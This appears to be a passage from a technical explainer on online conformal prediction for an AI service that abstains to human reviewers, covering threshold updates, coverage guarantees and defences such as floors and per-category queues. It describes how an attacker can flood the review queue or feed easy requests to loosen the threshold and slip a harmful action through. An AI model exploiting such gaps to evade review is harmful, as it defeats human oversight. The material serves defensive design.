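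To build the set, the system measures how badly each possible answer fits the model's prediction, and keeps those that fit no worse than the right answer did in a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past cases. After each case it learns the right answer and updates the working value $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, making later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, making them smaller, so nine successes cancel out one miss. In predictions of stock-market volatility, the method kept the error rate close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed setting failed badly on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

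The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses. After $T$ cases,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof is short. Adding up all the updates shows that

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

so the error rate can stay far from its target only if $\alpha_t$ keeps moving in one direction. It can't keep falling, because once it drops below zero the system returns every possible answer. Such a set always contains the right one, so $\text{err}_t$ is zero and $\alpha_t$ rises again. (In the other direction, a value above 1 produces an empty set, which is always an error and pushes $\alpha_t$ back down.)

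The guarantee against hostile inputs therefore depends on the system being able to abstain. Suppose an attacker controls every input and can make the system miss whenever its set leaves out any possible answer. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, 23 misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero. After that, the long-run error rate can be 10% only if the system returns every possible answer the other 90% of the time. The hypothetical service would then meet its error target while sending 9,000 of its 10,000 daily requests to four reviewers.

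Under a feedback rule, the attacker can also loosen the threshold without using the queue. Each easy request that the system gets right raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so 200 in a row raise it from 0.10 to 0.20. The next difficult request gets a smaller set, which on ordinary data would leave out the right answer about twice as often. A quota on reviews wouldn't stop this, since none of the 200 requests needs a review.

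The guarantee is also weak over short periods. Over 10,000 requests, it allows a deviation of 1.8 percentage points from a 10% target and 2 points from a 1% target, so with the 1% target the true rate could be three times what was intended. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that meeting a long-run target doesn't make a system reliable at any particular moment, or its sets informative. For example, a useless system that returned every possible answer nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time would have an error rate of exactly 10%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) limits how far the working value can drift over shorter intervals, without requiring the operator to know how fast the data are changing. That is closer to what an operator needs, because an attack may last only an hour.

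Larger steps make the rule react faster but also make it less stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that with a constant step, the threshold keeps fluctuating even when the data never change. Suppose the operator requires the error rate after $T$ cases to be within about $T^{-\beta}$ of its target, whatever the inputs. They prove that a well-designed rule can meet this requirement and still learn from ordinary data about as fast as a method with no such requirement if $\beta$ is at most 1/2, but not if it is larger. Even with a perfectly set threshold, the error rate varies by chance, and a stricter requirement forces the rule to correct for that variation. Over 10,000 cases, $T^{-1/2}$ is one percentage point, so an operator who requires a much smaller deviation makes the service worse under ordinary conditions.

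All of these rules require knowing whether each answer was right, which users rarely report in full. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that needs only a thumbs up or down on a language model's answers. Even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing all the earlier replies, the number of errors above the target over $T$ questions grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. But the method puts limiting errors ahead of limiting abstentions, and by the paper's definition a model that always replies "I don't know" meets the target exactly. The penalty for abstaining also doesn't depend on how many cases are waiting. The feedback rules therefore allow for an attacker but leave out the queue, which only the two queue-based rules include. Since those two don't allow for an attacker, an operator who needs both has to add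 limits by hand.

### Safer ways to loosen

The table compares several limits during the same attack of 200 forced abstentions a day. It assumes that 60% of requests concern actions the operator can undo, that the service has ten equally busy categories of which the attacker floods one, and that 100 of the ordinary abstentions have low priority:

| Response | Cases for review | Extra errors a day | What it gives up |
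|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 0.80 for everything | 400 | 50 | Safety on every kind of request |
| Stop at a floor of 0.85 | 550 | 25 | Service in a larger attack |
| Lower it to 0.80 for reversible actions only | 520 | 30, all reversible | Some relief for the reviewers |
| Lower it to 0.80 in the flooded category only | 670 | 5 | Enough relief to clear the queue |
| Set aside low-priority cases | 600 | 0 | Prompt answers for 100 users |

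**A floor** is the lowest value the threshold may take, however long the queue gets. With a floor of 0.85, the reviewers would receive 350 ordinary cases a day and have room for 290 forced abstentions. In a larger attack the queue would grow again, and the operator would have to refuse or delay cases. The floor would stop the fraudulent payment with a score of 0.84, but not one with a score of 0.87. It limits accidental errors much better than it limits what a determined attacker can get released.

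**Loosening only for reversible actions** deals with that problem more directly, because the payment would go to a reviewer at any queue length. The operator has to decide in advance which actions count as reversible. Correcting a product description doesn't help a customer who has already eaten something it wrongly called nut-free. People may also disagree about what is safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 agent actions. One called 87 of them safe and another only 45. A rule that allowed loosening only for reversible actions would exclude Waymo's update after the San Francisco power cut, because a car can't undo a bad decision to cross a junction.

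**Loosening by category** keeps most of the service at its normal threshold. In the example, it adds only five errors, but reviewers still receive 30 more cases a day than they can decide. It works better if each category has its own queue and reviewers take cases from the queues in turn, so that the excess cases wait in the flooded category's queue. Honest users of that category then bear the whole burden. Loosening by category also lets the attacker choose where review gets weaker, so the operator should never loosen a category just because its queue is long.

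Long queues can cause harm even when nobody loosens the threshold. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which their rule has no estimate yet of how harmful videos are. Text posts arrive first and build up a long queue, which keeps reviewers from ever reaching the videos. The software therefore gets no evidence against videos and keeps all of them, although 95% are harmful. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers didn't see a single video. The remedy was a separate queue, with room for one post, for types of post whose harm the software can't yet estimate. Reviewers serve this queue first, which takes some time away from urgent cases. An abstaining service could similarly reserve a few reviews a day for each category.

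Returning to the normal threshold slowly keeps the threshold from repeatedly rising and falling. Suppose the service has lowered it to 0.80 and the attack continues at 25 forced abstentions an hour. If the threshold returns to 0.90 as soon as the queue is empty, the reviewers' load rises from 50 cases an hour to 87.5, more than the 80 they can decide. The queue fills and the threshold drops again. If the service instead raises the threshold by 0.02 an hour, it can stop at 0.88, where load equals capacity. But a slow return also keeps the threshold low for longer. If the attack has already ended, returning in five steps adds about 12 errors compared with an immediate return, and gives the attacker four more hours to send the request they want to get through.

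Waiting before lowering the threshold gives only limited protection. If the service waits until the queue has been long for an hour, the attacker needs an initial burst of about 78 requests instead of 60, because reviewers clear about 18 more cases in that time. The delay is still worthwhile if someone uses the hour to check where the cases are coming from.

**Setting aside low-priority cases** is the only option in the table that causes no extra errors. The 100 cases can wait until after the attack, or the service can return no answer to them. Either way, the load falls to 600, so the invented service wouldn't have to loosen its threshold. An operator should try this before accepting more errors, provided that the people who wait lose little. If users could mark their own requests as urgent, the attacker would mark all of theirs, so priority has to depend on something the attacker can't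 freely choose, such as the type of action or the sum of money involved.

Naito suggests adjusting what people must do to enter the queue, much like a congestion charge, so that a surge burdens the people who submit extra work rather than making decisions less accurate. If the work the operator admits over any run of consecutive periods never exceeds capacity by more than $B$, the backlog never grows by more than $B$. For the invented service, a limit of 40 cases would keep the backlog to half an hour's work for the team. But if the average load stays even slightly above capacity, the backlog grows without limit.

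### Choosing the floor

The floor has to be in place before an attack, when nobody is under pressure to clear a queue. The invented service could choose it as follows:

1. **Remove the actions that must never go out unreviewed.** The test is the same as for failing open: if the operator couldn't tolerate the worst output an attacker could get released, the normal threshold is the floor for that type of action. Some systems have no room to loosen at all. Turan's guard, for instance, could avoid missing any dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones.

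2. **Set a maximum error rate for the rest.** This is the rate the operator could accept for the length of an attack, such as 1%, and not the normal target.

3. **Find the lowest threshold that meets it with a margin.** Suppose the designer tries 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on 10,000 held-out requests. At 0.80, the model makes 98 errors in 9,800 answers, which is exactly 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 1.2%. At 0.85, it makes 73 errors in 9,650 answers, or 0.76%. Allowing for luck and for having tried three thresholds, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.97%. The floor is therefore 0.85.

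4. **Attack the gap.** The held-out data contain only ordinary requests, so a tester looks for wrong answers that score between 0.85 and 0.90 and do as much harm as possible. If the tester can easily produce one that costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the floor is too low for that type of request. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 saves only 150 reviews a day, so a single success would cancel out nearly a week's savings.

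5. **Plan for the attack that the floor can't absorb.** The operator decides in advance which cases will wait and which will get no answer if there are more than 290 forced abstentions a day. The software should alert someone when it reaches the floor, and only a named person should be able to lower it further.

6. **Keep checking the released answers.** Once the threshold drops, reviewers no longer see the requests in the gap, so they can't notice if more of them are wrong than expected. The service should send a random tenth of these requests to review anyway, which at the floor means 15 a day. After a week, about 17 or 18 of the 105 sampled answers should be wrong. If more than 25 are, either the held-out data no longer resemble the service's traffic or someone is aiming at the gap, and the operator should raise the floor.
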